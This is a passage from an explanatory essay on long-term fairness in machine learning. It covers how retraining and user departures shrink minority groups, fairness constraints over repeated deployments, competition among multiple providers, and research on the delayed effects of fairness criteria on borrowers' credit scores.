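| Start | 75%, 66% | 931, 696 | 1,159 |
| After one retraining | 80%, 60% | 974, 396 | 1,017 |
| After two | 93%, 38% | 998, 8 | 927 |
| After three | 100%, 1% | 999, 0 | 999 |
| Equal accuracy | 71%, 71% | 851, 851 | 1,203 |

At the first retraining, the firm expects to serve 1,162 people correctly, three more than before, but 300 people from group 2 leave and the number drops to 1,017. The firm ends up with one group and serves fewer people than it did at the start, so it fails by its own standard and by any standard of fairness. Raab and colleagues have the firm take small steps instead of retraining fully, but the steps go in the same direction.

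They trace the mistake to a missing term. Let H be a measure of disparity. Its gradient, which gives the effect on H of a small change to the model, has two parts:

```
gradient of H  =  u  +  v

u:  the effect on the people who take part now
v:  the effect that comes from a change in who takes part
```

For a static criterion such as equal opportunity, both parts can matter. Suppose lowering the threshold would narrow the gap in true positive rates by two points among current applicants, but widen it by three points by changing who applies. A developer who calculates only u, the effect among current applicants, would lower the threshold and widen the gap by one point.

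When fairness is measured by the variance of participation rates, u is always zero. If the set of users is fixed, the rates are fixed too, so changing the model doesn't affect their variance. The developer then can't use these calculations to decide how to change the model, however large the gap is.

The starting point in the table shows how much v can include. Raising group 2's accuracy by one point there lowers group 1's by about 0.9 points. Among current users, the firm would serve about seven more people correctly in group 2 and eight fewer in group 1, so it decides against the change. But the change would also bring in about 42 people from group 2 and drive away about 11 from group 1. Counting these arrivals and departures, the firm would serve about 18 more people correctly, and the gap in participation would shrink by five points.

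In this case, a firm that predicted its own losses properly would move towards equality without any constraint, but that isn't always so. By the third row of the table, group 2 has eight users, and another point of accuracy would attract only one or two more. A firm that took full account of people's responses would still do better, locally, by letting the group leave, so only the constraint would make it change direction.

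### Finding a fair model one deployment at a time

Raab and colleagues' algorithm takes a small step in each round. Among the steps available, it picks the one that most reduces the predicted loss, with a penalty on long steps, subject to

```
predicted fall in H  ≥  α × H,    where H = variance − ε
```

If the variance is 0.02 above the cap and α is 0.5, the step must lower it by a predicted 0.01. Once the variance is below the cap, H is negative and the firm may let the variance rise a little in exchange for a lower loss. This procedure provably converges to a model that meets the cap and that no small change can improve, if the steps are small enough and every round has a permitted step.

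For this, the firm needs only the gradients at its current model, not the whole of D(θ). Raab and colleagues suggest estimating them by A/B testing, in which the firm gives randomly chosen users slightly different versions of the model and records who keeps using the service. They acknowledge that the estimates are noisy and that the noise can temporarily increase both disparity and loss.

The requirement that a permitted step exist causes a related difficulty. In the table's last row before the comparison, group 2 has an accuracy of about 1%. Raising it by ten points would bring back almost nobody, so an A/B test of that size would find no response and the firm wouldn't know which way to change the model. The method therefore works best while a group still has users.

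The experiments used real data, with an assumed participation curve in place of people's actual responses. For each task, Raab and colleagues trained 100 classifiers with different weights on the groups to find which combinations of group accuracies were possible, then ran 30 rounds. One task used 2018 census data from Alabama to predict people's incomes. Another used MovieLens film ratings to predict whether a person preferred mysteries to adventure films, with equal participation of men and women as the target. The researchers' algorithm met the cap in every experiment. The two alternatives, one that ignored people's responses and one that included them only in the loss, rarely did. On the income task, the method that ignored responses ended at the highest disparity, and the one that included them in the loss got stuck at an unequal outcome.

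These results show that the algorithm works as the theorem guarantees, but not how often a firm would need it. Raab and colleagues chose the starting points, response curves and caps to produce varied outcomes. In the income task, they also defined the two groups as people with high and low incomes, which is what the classifier predicts. Any classifier that leans towards predicting high incomes therefore serves one group better and the other worse, so the conflict between the groups is stronger than it would usually be between, say, women and men.

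In a version with three income groups, disparity rose for part of the run before it fell, which Raab and colleagues attribute to a large first step. They warn that a guarantee of eventual fairness still allows large violations over many rounds, which may be unacceptable in practice. Such violations matter more outside their model because they assume that people return as soon as the service improves, but someone who gave up on a speech recogniser last year may never try it again.

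### Keeping repeated training stable

Many developers won't run experiments of this kind and will keep retraining on the users they have. They need to know whether training with a fairness term in the objective still leads to a settled outcome. Jin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in a revised version of the paper with the 70/30 example, argue that with two common fairness terms it may not.

One approach is to penalize the gap between the groups' losses. In one example, the model is a single number θ, and the groups' losses are (1 + θ)² and (1 − 2θ)². The gap is zero at θ = 0, where both losses are 1, and at θ = 2, where both are 9. The penalty is therefore zero for both models, although the losses at θ = 2 are nine times as high for both groups. If the penalty is strong enough, the objective has a second local minimum between θ = 0 and θ = 2, where a training method can get stuck. The objective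 is then not convex, so the standard proof that repeated training converges doesn't apply.

The example uses a weaker penalty. At that strength, the objective is slightly non-convex but still has a single lowest point, and the groups' shares don't change, so retraining would give the same model every time. The 2024 version treats convexity as necessary for convergence, while the 2026 version says only that convergence isn't guaranteed without it and refers to a separate experiment in which training failed to settle.

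The second choice is DRO. In this example, the two groups have the values 1 and −1, and the first group's share, (1 + θ)/2, starts at 40%. Within the permitted distance, the worst reweighting for the current model gives the first group 60% of the weight. Jin and colleagues fit the model to that mix and get θ = 0.2. The first group then grows to 60%, so the worst reweighting now gives it 40% of the weight, and the next model is θ = −0.2. The model keeps alternating between 0.2 and −0.2.

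But this cycle comes from working in two steps, first choosing the weights that are worst for the old model and then fitting a new model to them. DRO as Hashimoto and colleagues define it picks the model with the lowest loss under its own worst-case weights. In this example that model is θ = 0, where everyone's loss is 1 under any weights. The groups become equal after one round and nothing changes after that. The example shows a risk of the two-step shortcut, which developers might take, but it doesn't show that DRO itself fails to converge. Hashimoto and colleagues did not, however, prove that it converges.

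Jin and colleagues replace the penalty on gaps with a penalty on squared losses. With c for the strength of the penalty, the developer minimises

```
share_A × L_A + share_B × L_B  +  c × ( share_A × L_A² + share_B × L_B² )
```

This penalty stays convex when the losses are convex and nonnegative. Making the better-served group worse off never reduces the penalty, so there is no incentive to level down. A version without group labels squares each person's loss instead of each group's. A third version multiplies each group's weight by 1 + (c × the group's loss in the previous round). Because these weights change gradually, this version avoids the cycle. In the example with values 1 and −1, setting c = 1 moves the model from −0.2 to −0.004 in one retraining.

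Their main theorem says that repeated training with any of these objectives converges to a single stable state if

```
sensitivity × (1 + B / γ)  <  1
```

Sensitivity measures how far the next population moves when the model or the current population changes by one unit. γ measures how curved the loss is, and B measures how quickly the slope of the objective can change. B grows with the strength of the penalty, so a developer who wants more fairness needs a less sensitive population. For squared loss on values between 0 and 1 with c = 1, sensitivity must be below 1/8 for the penalty on squared group losses and below 1/3 for the version that adjusts the weights.

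The 70/30 example is outside both limits. If the model stays the same, a population with 60% of users in group A and one with 70% remain ten points apart in the next round, so the sensitivity is at least 1. The penalty slows group B's decline but can't stop it. With c = 1, the first model is 0.63 instead of 0.70, and group A has 79% of users after three rounds instead of 85%. However strong the penalty, the model stays closer to the larger group's value, so that group keeps growing. Group B could survive only if new users kept arriving at a constant rate, as they do in Hashimoto and colleagues' model.

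When training converges, Jin and colleagues prove that a stronger penalty never leads to a larger gap in losses between two groups. They assume that the majority always has the lower loss and that a larger gap in losses leads to a larger gap in size. For weak penalties, they show that the improvement is proportional to the product of the two groups' shares of users. That product is 0.25 for equal groups but about 0.02 when one group has 98% of users. Like average-loss training, the penalty weights each group by its size, and it helps a group least when few of its users remain.

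In the simulations by Jin and colleagues, every group kept a minimum share, and shares moved only part of the way each round. On invented data with two groups, stronger penalties gave smaller gaps in loss. On credit records grouped by age, the two methods that use group labels barely changed the final gap, which stayed near 0.047. The method without labels reduced it to about 0.03, with a somewhat higher overall loss. Jin and colleagues also tested handwritten digits with a small neural network, for which the theorem doesn't hold. In the 2024 version of their paper, the methods still reduced unfairness there, but two of the three were unstable at the strongest setting.

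### Other definitions of fairness over time

One could also place requirements on a future population other than participation rates and losses in a settled state. *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (Hu and Zhang, 2022) examines how much people's group will still affect the decisions about them at a chosen future date.

The measure is the difference in acceptance rates on the chosen date between two hypothetical runs of the same lending policy. In one run, people start with finances typical of the advantaged group, and in the other, with finances typical of the disadvantaged group. The lender treats everyone as a member of the disadvantaged group in both runs, so any difference comes from people's starting finances and how earlier decisions changed them. The developer can exclude differences that arise through features the lender doesn't influence and may justifiably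 use. A second constraint limits direct discrimination in each round.

In a simulation of five rounds of lending, the final difference was 34 percentage points without a constraint, 35 under equal opportunity, 48 under demographic parity and 0.2 under Hu and Zhang's method. Their method's accuracy in the last round was 69%, compared with 92% for the unconstrained model. When the starting data were Taiwanese credit card records, the difference after four rounds was 0.3 points under their method and 30 to 43 points under the other models. Their method's accuracy was again 69%, compared with 81% to 84% for the others.

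The lender in these tests knew exactly how loans changed people's finances, because Hu and Zhang had written the rule. They point out that a rule learned from data would introduce further errors. Their simulated borrowers also stay for the whole period. If people can leave, the definition must also specify whether to count those who would no longer apply on the chosen date.

Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, don't assume that the developer knows the rule. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. The developer tries to minimise the total loss over a fixed number of rounds while keeping the total violation of a fairness criterion below a limit. The criterion can be static or a property of the population, such as equal shares of qualified people across groups.

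Adding up results over time lets a developer accept a short-term loss. In one population simulated by Yin and colleagues, a high acceptance rate brings high returns at first but later lowers the share of people who are qualified. A lender who optimised each round separately caused this decline. Yin and colleagues' algorithm gave up some early returns and moved both groups towards high qualification rates.

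They prove that total violations and total excess loss grow at most in proportion to the square root of the number of episodes, so the bound on the average per episode halves each time the number of episodes quadruples. An episode is a complete run of many rounds, after which the population starts afresh. Their main comparison used 150 rounds per episode. A lender that retrains every month would take more than twelve years to complete one such episode, and it could not then restart its population.

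Their total also lets good treatment later make up for bad treatment earlier. That may be reasonable for people who stay throughout, but a speaker who left in the third month gains nothing from a better recogniser in the tenth. Only other members of the group benefit. A definition that depended on history could separately record what each person or cohort had already experienced. Yin and colleagues' basic model describes the population only by its present features, labels and groups, although they acknowledge that real responses may also depend on history.

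Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani (2022), in *Dynamic Positive Reinforcement For Long-Term Fairness*, deal directly with who applies. An employer or college selects a fixed proportion of its applicants and has a target for one group's share of those selected. If the group's share of successful applicants exceeds its share of all applicants, more of its members apply next time:

```
next share of applicants = current share + η × (share of those selected − current share)
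```

In each round the selector maximises the average score of the people it selects, minus a penalty for missing the target. When both groups have the same distribution of scores, the group's share of those selected always lies between its current share of applicants and the target. Puranik and colleagues prove that the pool then approaches the target, provided there are many applicants and η declines slowly enough. In a simulation with a target of 40%, pools that started at 10% and 90% both reached it. When the score distributions differed and the selector took only the top tenth, the pool settled above the target, because the group's scores were more spread out and it had more people at the very top.

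In this model, demographic parity keeps the makeup of the applicant pool fixed, because each group's share of those selected equals its share of applicants. To raise a group's share of applicants, the selector has to depart from parity until the share reaches its target. Suppose 10% of applicants come from the group and the selector takes 30% of all applicants. If it gives the group 20% of the places, it selects 60% of the group and 27% of everyone else. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.44, which fails the four-fifths rule. To pass, the selector could give the group at most about 12% of the places. With η at 0.05, as in the simulation, the group's share of applicants would then rise by about a tenth of a percentage point per round.

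| | What the definition measures | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Raab and colleagues | Variance of participation rates | The number of potential users in each group, and how participation responds to small changes |
| Jin and colleagues | Gap in losses once model and population settle | That people respond weakly enough for training to converge |
| Hu and Zhang | Effect of people's group on decisions at a future date | The causal links between decisions and later features |
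| Yin and colleagues | Total violation over a period | The current population, and a description of it in which its changes are simple enough to learn |
| Puranik and colleagues | A group's share of those selected, compared with a target | That selecting more of a group encourages others to apply |

### Who could know all this?

One objection is that developers don't have this knowledge, and that outsiders couldn't check it if they did. Jin and colleagues raise it against earlier work, including that of Hu and Zhang and of Raab and colleagues, which they say requires a fully known causal model. This overstates what Raab and colleagues need, since their algorithm uses only the response to small changes around the current model. Gohar and colleagues describe another approach, which is to estimate D(θ) from data and then optimise against the estimate.

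Using a static criterion has the same problem. A developer who retrains under equal opportunity and expects the result to last is assuming that v is zero, meaning nobody's decision to take part depends on the model. That assumption is no better supported than a rough estimate of how people respond, and it is probably worse for a product that people can easily abandon.

The objection is much stronger when applied to measurement. Suppose the speech recogniser has 200 minority speakers, of whom 74% normally stay, and the developer gives half of them a changed model. With 100 people in each half, the difference in retention has a standard error of about six points, so the developer can't distinguish an effect smaller than about twelve points from chance. To detect a two-point effect reliably, it would need about 8,000 minority speakers in each half. The estimates are worst for the groups that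 most need protection, and they get worse as a group shrinks. A short test also misses people who put up with a bad product for a year before leaving, and those who never join because a friend complained.

People's responses can change too. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) criticises existing long-term fairness frameworks because they don't account for how the dynamics change when people respond strategically to a policy. A lender might correctly estimate how borrowers react to rejection, then find that they react differently once they have worked out its new rule.

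One response is to avoid waiting for the population to change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) contrasts policies that steer a population until the groups respond alike with its own two-stage mechanism, which takes the groups' differences as given and adjusts the stakes attached to a decision. But the paper acknowledges that this means treating the groups differently, and it specifies how.

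Puranik and colleagues' selector needs the least information. It doesn't use η, so it can work without knowing how strongly applicants respond, as long as selecting more people from a group makes others more likely to apply. A developer of a speech recogniser could similarly improve the model for the group with the lowest participation, check whether more of its members use the product, and continue if they do. This does not guarantee the best outcome, and the developer must still estimate how many people in each group could be using the product. But if the developer is wrong about the direction of the effect, they will eventually see it in the participation figures.

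## When leaving means choosing another provider

The models so far include only one service, so anyone who stops using it counts as lost. But a speaker who gives up on one speech recogniser may switch to another that transcribes their speech more accurately. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) study markets where people can switch and every service retrains on its own users. They find that switching and retraining lower the total loss across the market, and that a small group can end up better served than it would be by a single provider.

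### How two services divide the users

In this model the groups have fixed sizes and divide their use among several services. People move towards services where their group has a lower loss, and each service adjusts its model to lower the average loss of its current users. Dean and colleagues call this behaviour *risk-reducing*, since "risk" is their word for average loss. People can switch slowly, and developers can improve their models in small steps. The quantity to follow is

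```
total loss = sum, over all groups and services, of
             group's share of the population
             × share of the group that uses the service
             × group's loss at that service
```

This sum falls when people move to a service with a lower loss while the models stay the same. It also falls when a service retrains while its users stay the same, because that service's part of the sum falls and the other parts don't change.

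The earlier toy example used squared distance as the loss, with 800 people at −1 (group A) and 200 at +1 (group B). A single service would set its model to −0.6. With two services, X might start with 400 people from group A and 90 from group B, and Y with 400 and 110. X's model would then be at −0.63 and Y's at −0.57. Both suit group A far better than group B, but group B is slightly better off with Y. Each round, a tenth of the people using the worse service for their group switch to the other, and then both services retrain.

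| Round | X's model | Y's model | A's average loss | B's average loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.63 | −0.57 | 0.16 | 2.55 | 0.64 |
| 5 | −0.83 | −0.23 | 0.19 | 2.00 | 0.56 |
| 10 | −0.91 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 1.26 | 0.43 |
| 20 | −0.97 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 40 | −1.00 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

An initial difference of 20 users is enough to give each group its own service. Group A's average loss rises for a while because the members still with Y get worse service as Y's model moves towards group B. With a single provider, the same feedback between retraining and departures drives the smaller group out.

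Dean and colleagues prove which outcomes can last when losses are convex. A *segmented* outcome, in which every group uses just one service, is stable if each group strictly prefers its own service and each service has the single best model for its users. A group can remain spread over several services only if all of them give it the same loss and each already has the ideal model for that group. Two services that both compromise at −0.6 don't meet this condition, so any small difference between them grows. This is because the lowest total loss the services can achieve is a concave function of how users are divided among them. Its graph is shaped like a dome, so its lowest points are at the corners, where no group is split.

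Dean and colleagues also simulated three services that predict commuting times from California census data. Six racial groups, which made up between 1.2% and 61% of the population, started out spread almost evenly across the services and ended up segmented. Real markets show similar patterns. For example, people of African descent are less likely to use the large genetic testing company 23andMe and more likely to use the specialist AfricanAncestry. Dean and colleagues say retraining may reinforce such patterns, but they don't claim it is the main cause.

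### A small group can still end up with the wrong partner

When there are more groups than services, some groups have to share a service, and the way they are divided may not be the best one. Suppose two groups each make up 45% of users and have the values 0 and 1, and a third makes up 10% and has the value 5. With two services, the best arrangement gives the large groups a shared model at 0.5 and the small group its own model. The total loss is then 0.225, and the small group's loss is zero.

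But the market can also settle with one service at 0 for the first group and another at 1.73 for the other two. The small group's loss is then 10.7 and the total is 1.31. Nobody wants to switch, because even the small group would have a loss of 25 at the other service. Its members are badly served despite choosing the better service. They are still better off than with a single provider, whose model would be at 0.95 and give them a loss of 16.4.

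The outcome depends on where the market starts. Dean and colleagues show that finding the best division of users among providers is equivalent to a clustering problem that is computationally hard in general, so we have no reason to expect self-interested users and providers to reach it by switching and retraining.

Having more services generally lowers the total loss. If a service splits into two identical copies while at least one of its groups doesn't yet have its ideal model, a small difference between the copies leads to a lower total loss. In a simulation with 50 groups, the total loss fell as services kept splitting, but some groups' losses rose.

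### What has to be true for switching to protect people

Group B did well in the two-service example because it had an alternative, could switch easily and could tell which service was better, and because Y was willing to adapt to a group of 200 people. Each of these conditions can fail.

Switching achieves little if the alternatives make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated firms that use language models to rank job applicants, with each firm interviewing the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting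 errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Habit can also keep people with the same service. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) models people who sometimes choose the service with the lowest loss and otherwise use the one they habitually prefer. If they follow habit at least half the time, a service can end up with a model that fits its regular users perfectly and everyone else arbitrarily badly, even though a single model could have served the whole population well. This doesn't harm people who are happy with their usual service, but someone who wants to leave may find that no other service has learned to serve people like them.

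Narang and colleagues propose that a service query its rivals' models and train partly on those models' predictions. In a test that predicted employment from census data, this raised one service's accuracy on the whole population from about 60% to 78%, and 50 queried examples were enough for most of the improvement. The researchers simulated people's habits by assigning each person a preferred service based on their features, so the test shows that the remedy can work, but not how strong real habits are.

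People also need some idea of which service suits them. *Competing AI* (Ginart, Zhang and Kwon, 2020) simulated eight services that predict income from census records. When users could usually pick out an accurate service, one service came to specialise in men and another in women, but none specialised when users chose at random. Even for well-informed users, quality eventually fell as the number of services grew, because each had too little data to learn from.

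In *Learning from Streaming Data when Users Choose*, Su and Dean (2024) prove that even when some users choose at random, the services' models converge to a point where no small change would lower the overall loss. But that loss includes the users who chose badly, and their mistakes can hurt a minority more. Suppose one in five people in the two-service example picks at random, so a tenth of each group is always on the wrong service. Group A's average loss is then 0.19 and group B's is 0.72. The 80 misplaced members of group A make up almost a third of Y's users and shift its model away from group B, while the 20 misplaced members of group B hardly affect X's model.

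Finally, another provider must have an incentive to serve the group. In *A Market for Accuracy*, Einav and Rosenfeld (2025) study firms that train for market share, where each user picks at random among the firms that predict correctly for them. If only one firm predicts correctly for a user, that user is worth twice as much to the firm as one it shares with a rival, so firms look for groups of users their rivals get wrong. In their experiments, a few firms were enough to serve almost the maximum possible number of users.

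This incentive is weak for small groups. Suppose no model can serve both a majority of 80% and a minority of 20%. A second firm would get 40% of the market by sharing the majority and 20% by serving the minority, so it would choose the majority. The fifth firm would be the first to gain more from the minority, since a fifth of the majority is only 16% of the market. For a minority of 5%, the first would be the twentieth firm, or an even later one if serving the minority meant paying for new training data.

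A provider that can tailor its service to each user doesn't have to choose between groups. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies AI providers that want to steer users towards their own goals, such as a drug company whose medical assistant favours its products. If providers can personalise, and their goals overlap with users' interests in the right way, competition gives every user nearly the benefit they would get from a provider that shared their goals and knew what all the providers know. Users can learn almost nothing useful under the same conditions if each provider has to offer everyone the same model. Personalisation could therefore bring a minority the benefits of specialisation without a separate provider, but the proof assumes that users can work out which provider is best for them.

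### A speech recogniser, a lender and a benefits agency

Speech recognition fits the argument fairly well. Speakers and developers both want fewer errors, and speakers can see the errors. According to *AfriVox-v2* (2026), models with word error rates below 5% on standard English benchmarks do five to ten times worse on African accents, which leaves room for a specialist. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) finds that models tuned on African English are competitive in accuracy and respond faster. TechCabal's *Nigerian AI startup Intron expands speech recognition platform to 57 languages* (2026) describes one such product, trained on locally collected speech. In Intron's own tests, it beat systems from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft on African names and places.

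Intron collected that speech deliberately rather than waiting for dissatisfied users to switch from a general service. Many speakers also don't choose their recogniser. If a bank's phone system gets a customer's words wrong, the customer would have to change banks to get a different recogniser.

Lending fits less well, because borrowers want approval, not accuracy. A borrower who will default prefers a lender that wrongly accepts them, and switching to that lender raises its loss and can raise the total loss. *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting* (Shekhtman and Dean, 2024) shows that if lenders retrain only on current customers, their models may never stop changing. Once a lender turns away the likely defaulters, it has no data on them, so its next model may accept them again. If lenders also train on past customers, and some model could identify every defaulter, the lenders eventually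 classify all their customers correctly and the defaulters leave the market. The lenders intend this, so the fairness question is whether people who would have repaid also leave.

A choice of lenders has not removed differences in price between groups. *Systemic Fairness* (Ray, Padmanabhan and Bouayad, 2023) cites research on US mortgages which found that traditional lenders charged Latino and African-American borrowers 0.079 percentage points more interest than otherwise similar borrowers. Lenders that relied more on algorithms still charged them 0.053 points more.

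The argument fails for public benefits because a claimant whom the agency wrongly rejects can't apply to a competitor. Dean and colleagues' main result still holds there, which shows how little it guarantees. They suggest treating people who opt out as users of a "null learner", an option that never changes. Suppose this option has a loss of 1, and the toy example has only one real service, at −0.6. Group B leaves because its loss with the service is 2.56. The service then moves to −1. Together these changes reduce the total loss from 0.64 to 0.20, even though a fifth of the population now gets nothing from the service.

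### Fair services in an unfair market

Equal opportunity and demographic parity compare groups within one service, so they can miss differences between services. Suppose lender X accepts 90% of qualified applicants from each group and lender Y accepts 60%, so both satisfy equal opportunity. If 95% of group A's qualified applicants go to X and 95% of group B's go to Y, 88.5% of qualified applicants in group A get a loan, but only 61.5% in group B do. The same example applies to demographic parity if the percentages refer to all applicants rather than only qualified ones.

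A gap in error rates between two groups can persist even when everyone is free to switch providers, so it doesn't prove that something is stopping the worse-served group from leaving. Suppose one speech recogniser has an error rate of 5% for majority speakers, who use it, but would have 25% for minority speakers, who therefore use another with an error rate of 15%. The minority speakers have chosen their best available option and still get three times as many errors. An auditor who checks either service will find too few users from one of the groups to compare the two.

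Even when people apply to every lender, fair lenders don't guarantee a fair market. Gradwohl and colleagues consider two lenders that each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants from both groups. For group A, each lender has its own model and their mistakes are independent, so both reject only 4% of qualified applicants. For group B, both lenders buy the same model from a third party, so anyone whom one rejects, the other rejects too, and 20% get no loan. The gap across the market is 16 points. In general it is

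```
gap = β × (1 − β) × (difference between the groups in how correlated the lenders' mistakes are)
```

where β is the share of qualified applicants that each lender rejects. The gap is also 16 points if the lenders' mistakes are independent but only one of them serves group B.

Making each lender fairer can even widen the gap between groups across the market. Gradwohl and colleagues tested this on about 890,000 loans from Lending Club, a lending platform. The data had no demographic information, so they compared people with and without a mortgage. When two competing models were each trained on only 300 loans, adjusting both for equal opportunity increased the market-wide gap in almost 80% of runs. With 100,000 loans, it did so in 16% to 30% of runs. The gaps can be small. In one run where the adjustment widened the gap, it rose from 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points.

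A regulator could instead look at whom each firm serves. *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (2025) proves that if each of n firms serves the same share of every group to within ε, the share of people whom no firm serves differs between groups by at most n × ε. With five firms and a tolerance of two percentage points, the difference is at most ten points. The regulator can check each firm separately, but the bound doesn't cover how well the firms serve people. Requiring nearly equal shares would also forbid the outcome of the two-service example, where Y serves all of group B and none of group A, even though both groups have almost no loss.

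Whether to forbid that outcome depends on how harmful the separation is. Dean and colleagues note that lower losses may outweigh the harm in some settings, but not where each service should have a proportional mix of groups. Few people would object to separate speech recognisers for different accents, but separate lenders for different racial groups would be hard to defend even if both made equally good decisions.

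## Whether static criteria do worse than no criterion

Critics of equal opportunity and demographic parity may be making any of three claims. The first is that a system meeting the criterion today may become unfair later. The second is that a group can keep declining even if the developer meets the criterion every round. The third and most serious is that the criterion leaves a group worse off than it would have been with no criterion. A developer who accepts only the first two has a reason to add other safeguards, but not to drop the criterion.

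The evidence so far is enough to establish the first two claims. A lender's true positive rates can become unequal after a single round of departures, which disproves any guarantee that they stay equal. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues proved that a group's share of customers can fall in every round under equal opportunity or demographic parity. But this doesn't show that the criterion caused the decline. To show that, we would need to know what the same lender would have done without the criterion.

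In the running example, equal opportunity causes some harm. If errors drive people away, group B ends up with 294 customers after retraining under equal opportunity, compared with 333 if the lender had no criterion and chose the best threshold for each group.

"No criterion" can also mean a single threshold for everyone, since the law may forbid separate thresholds for racial groups. In simulations by Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, the better-predicted group also came to dominate under a single threshold, so static criteria look no worse than that baseline.

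### When a loan does more harm than a rejection

The best-known evidence of harm is about credit scores. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a bank that makes one round of loans to two groups. Borrowers' scores rise if they repay and fall if they default. Rejected applicants keep the same score on average, and nobody leaves.

In their main experiment a repaid loan adds 75 points and a default subtracts 150. The bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. If p is an applicant's chance of repaying, and the profit on a repaid loan is 1, then

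```
expected change in score  =  75 × p − 150 × (1 − p)     positive if p > 2/3
expected profit           =   1 × p −   4 × (1 − p)     positive if p > 4/5
```

A bank that only wants profit lends to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying. All of them can expect their scores to rise, so no group's average falls. Liu and colleagues prove this for any bank that needs a higher chance of repayment to profit than the borrower needs to benefit. They think this condition usually holds, because a bank loses the loan amount when a borrower defaults but earns only interest when the borrower repays.

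People with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying would benefit from loans that this bank refuses. A criterion that makes the bank lend more can help them, but it can also make the bank lend too much. In this invented example, a disadvantaged group has the following members, and the bank accepts the highest scores first.

| Members, highest scores first | Chance of repaying | Expected change for each borrower | Change in the group's average if the bank stops here |
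|---|---|---|---|
| First 20% | 90% | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| Next 20% | 75% | +18.8 | +14.3 |
| Next 20% | 60% | −15 | +11.3 |
| Last 40% | 40% | −60 | −12.8 |

The last column gives four points on what Liu and colleagues call the *outcome curve*, which plots the change in a group's average score against its acceptance rate. The curve rises while the bank is adding borrowers who benefit, peaks at 40%, and then falls. Without a criterion, the bank stops at 20%, and the group's average rises by 10.5 points. Any rate between 20% and about 61% produces a larger gain. Between 61% and 79%, the average still rises, but by less than it would without a criterion, which Liu and colleagues call *relative harm*. At about 79% the average does not change, and above that it falls, which they call *active harm*.

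Demographic parity can put the bank almost anywhere on this curve. Suppose 85% of people in the other group have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 40% chance. Without a criterion, the bank would accept 85% of that group. Under demographic parity, it has to use one acceptance rate for both groups, and the most profitable rate depends on the groups' relative sizes.

| Disadvantaged group's share of applicants | Most profitable common rate | Change in the group's average score |
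|---|---|---|
| More than two-thirds | 20% | +10.5 |
| One-third to two-thirds | 40% | +14.3 |
| One-fifth to one-third | 60% | +11.3 |
| Less than one-fifth | 85% | −3.8 |

When the disadvantaged group is small, the bank loses more by turning away good customers in the large group than by making bad loans in the small one. Above a 60% acceptance rate, each extra loan to the disadvantaged group loses 2 and each extra loan to the other group earns 0.5, so raising the shared rate is profitable if the other group is more than four times as large. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if accepting the disadvantaged group at the other group's usual rate would lower its average score, demographic parity will lower it whenever the group is small enough.

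Equal opportunity can also lower the group's average. In this example it does so if the group makes up less than about 13% of applicants, compared with 20% under demographic parity. Equal opportunity can also make the bank lend too little. If a group consists mainly of very safe and very risky borrowers, the bank may already accept nearly all of those who would repay. The bank can then satisfy equal opportunity by accepting fewer of them, to match a lower true positive rate in the other group. Demographic parity never reduces lending to a group that the bank would otherwise accept less often. Liu and colleagues found that either criterion can help a group in cases where the other harms it.

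Departures would change the group's share of applicants. If people left evenly across the four bands and the group fell from 25% of applicants to 15%, demographic parity would go from raising the group's average score by 11.3 points to lowering it by 3.8, even though the bank would satisfy the criterion both times. Liu and colleagues don't study departures, but this reversal follows from their result about small groups.

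### The credit-score experiment

Liu and colleagues applied the model to the TransUnion scores that Hardt and colleagues had used. They compared black people with white people and set the groups' shares at 18% and 82%, based on national figures.

When a default lost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity made the bank lend so much that black people's average score fell. Equal opportunity and the policy without a criterion had similar effects, and neither lowered the average. When a default lost ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the three policies lowered it. At that ratio, the bank needs a 91% chance of repayment to break even, so it is already much more cautious, and a criterion that makes it lend more is less likely to lower the average.

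The experiment shows that demographic parity can cause harm with realistic score distributions. It is weaker evidence about how often this happens, because Liu and colleagues chose the sizes of the score gains and losses. They also kept Hardt and colleagues' broad definition of default, which counts missed payments on any account. Using the resulting default rate as the risk of a new loan probably overstates the harm of extra lending.

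The bank in this model also knows how likely applicants with each score are to repay. If a bank instead underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay, it lends too little to that group with or without a criterion, so lending more is more likely to help the group. Liu and colleagues conclude that possible measurement error counts in favour of the criteria.

They also suggest a policy that doesn't compare groups. The bank decides how much profit it will give up, then picks the threshold that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most. In the invented example, it would accept 40% of that group whatever the group's size. The bank expects to lose 0.25 units on each borrower in the second 20%, so it gives up 5 units of profit for every 100 members of the group. Both this policy and any claim that demographic parity will help require a good estimate of how loans change scores.

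### A lending simulation in which people leave

*Long-term effects of fairness metrics on population dynamics* (Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), presented at a workshop in May, simulates lending to applicants whose features can change and who can leave. The simulation runs for five steps and uses 4,000 artificial applicants to train the lender's model and 1,000 to test it. Each applicant is equally likely to be in the protected or the unprotected group and has two features that help predict repayment.

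A repaid loan improves the borrower's features, and a default worsens them by the same amount. Features also rise a little at every step whatever the lender decides, by 0.2 in the protected group and 1.0 in the other. The groups' features would therefore diverge even if the lender made no loans.

Each applicant has ten neighbours in a fixed social network, eight from their own group and two from the other, and can see whether those neighbours get loans. People who get a loan stay. A rejected applicant leaves if any of these is true:

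- The applicant would have defaulted, so the rejection was correct.
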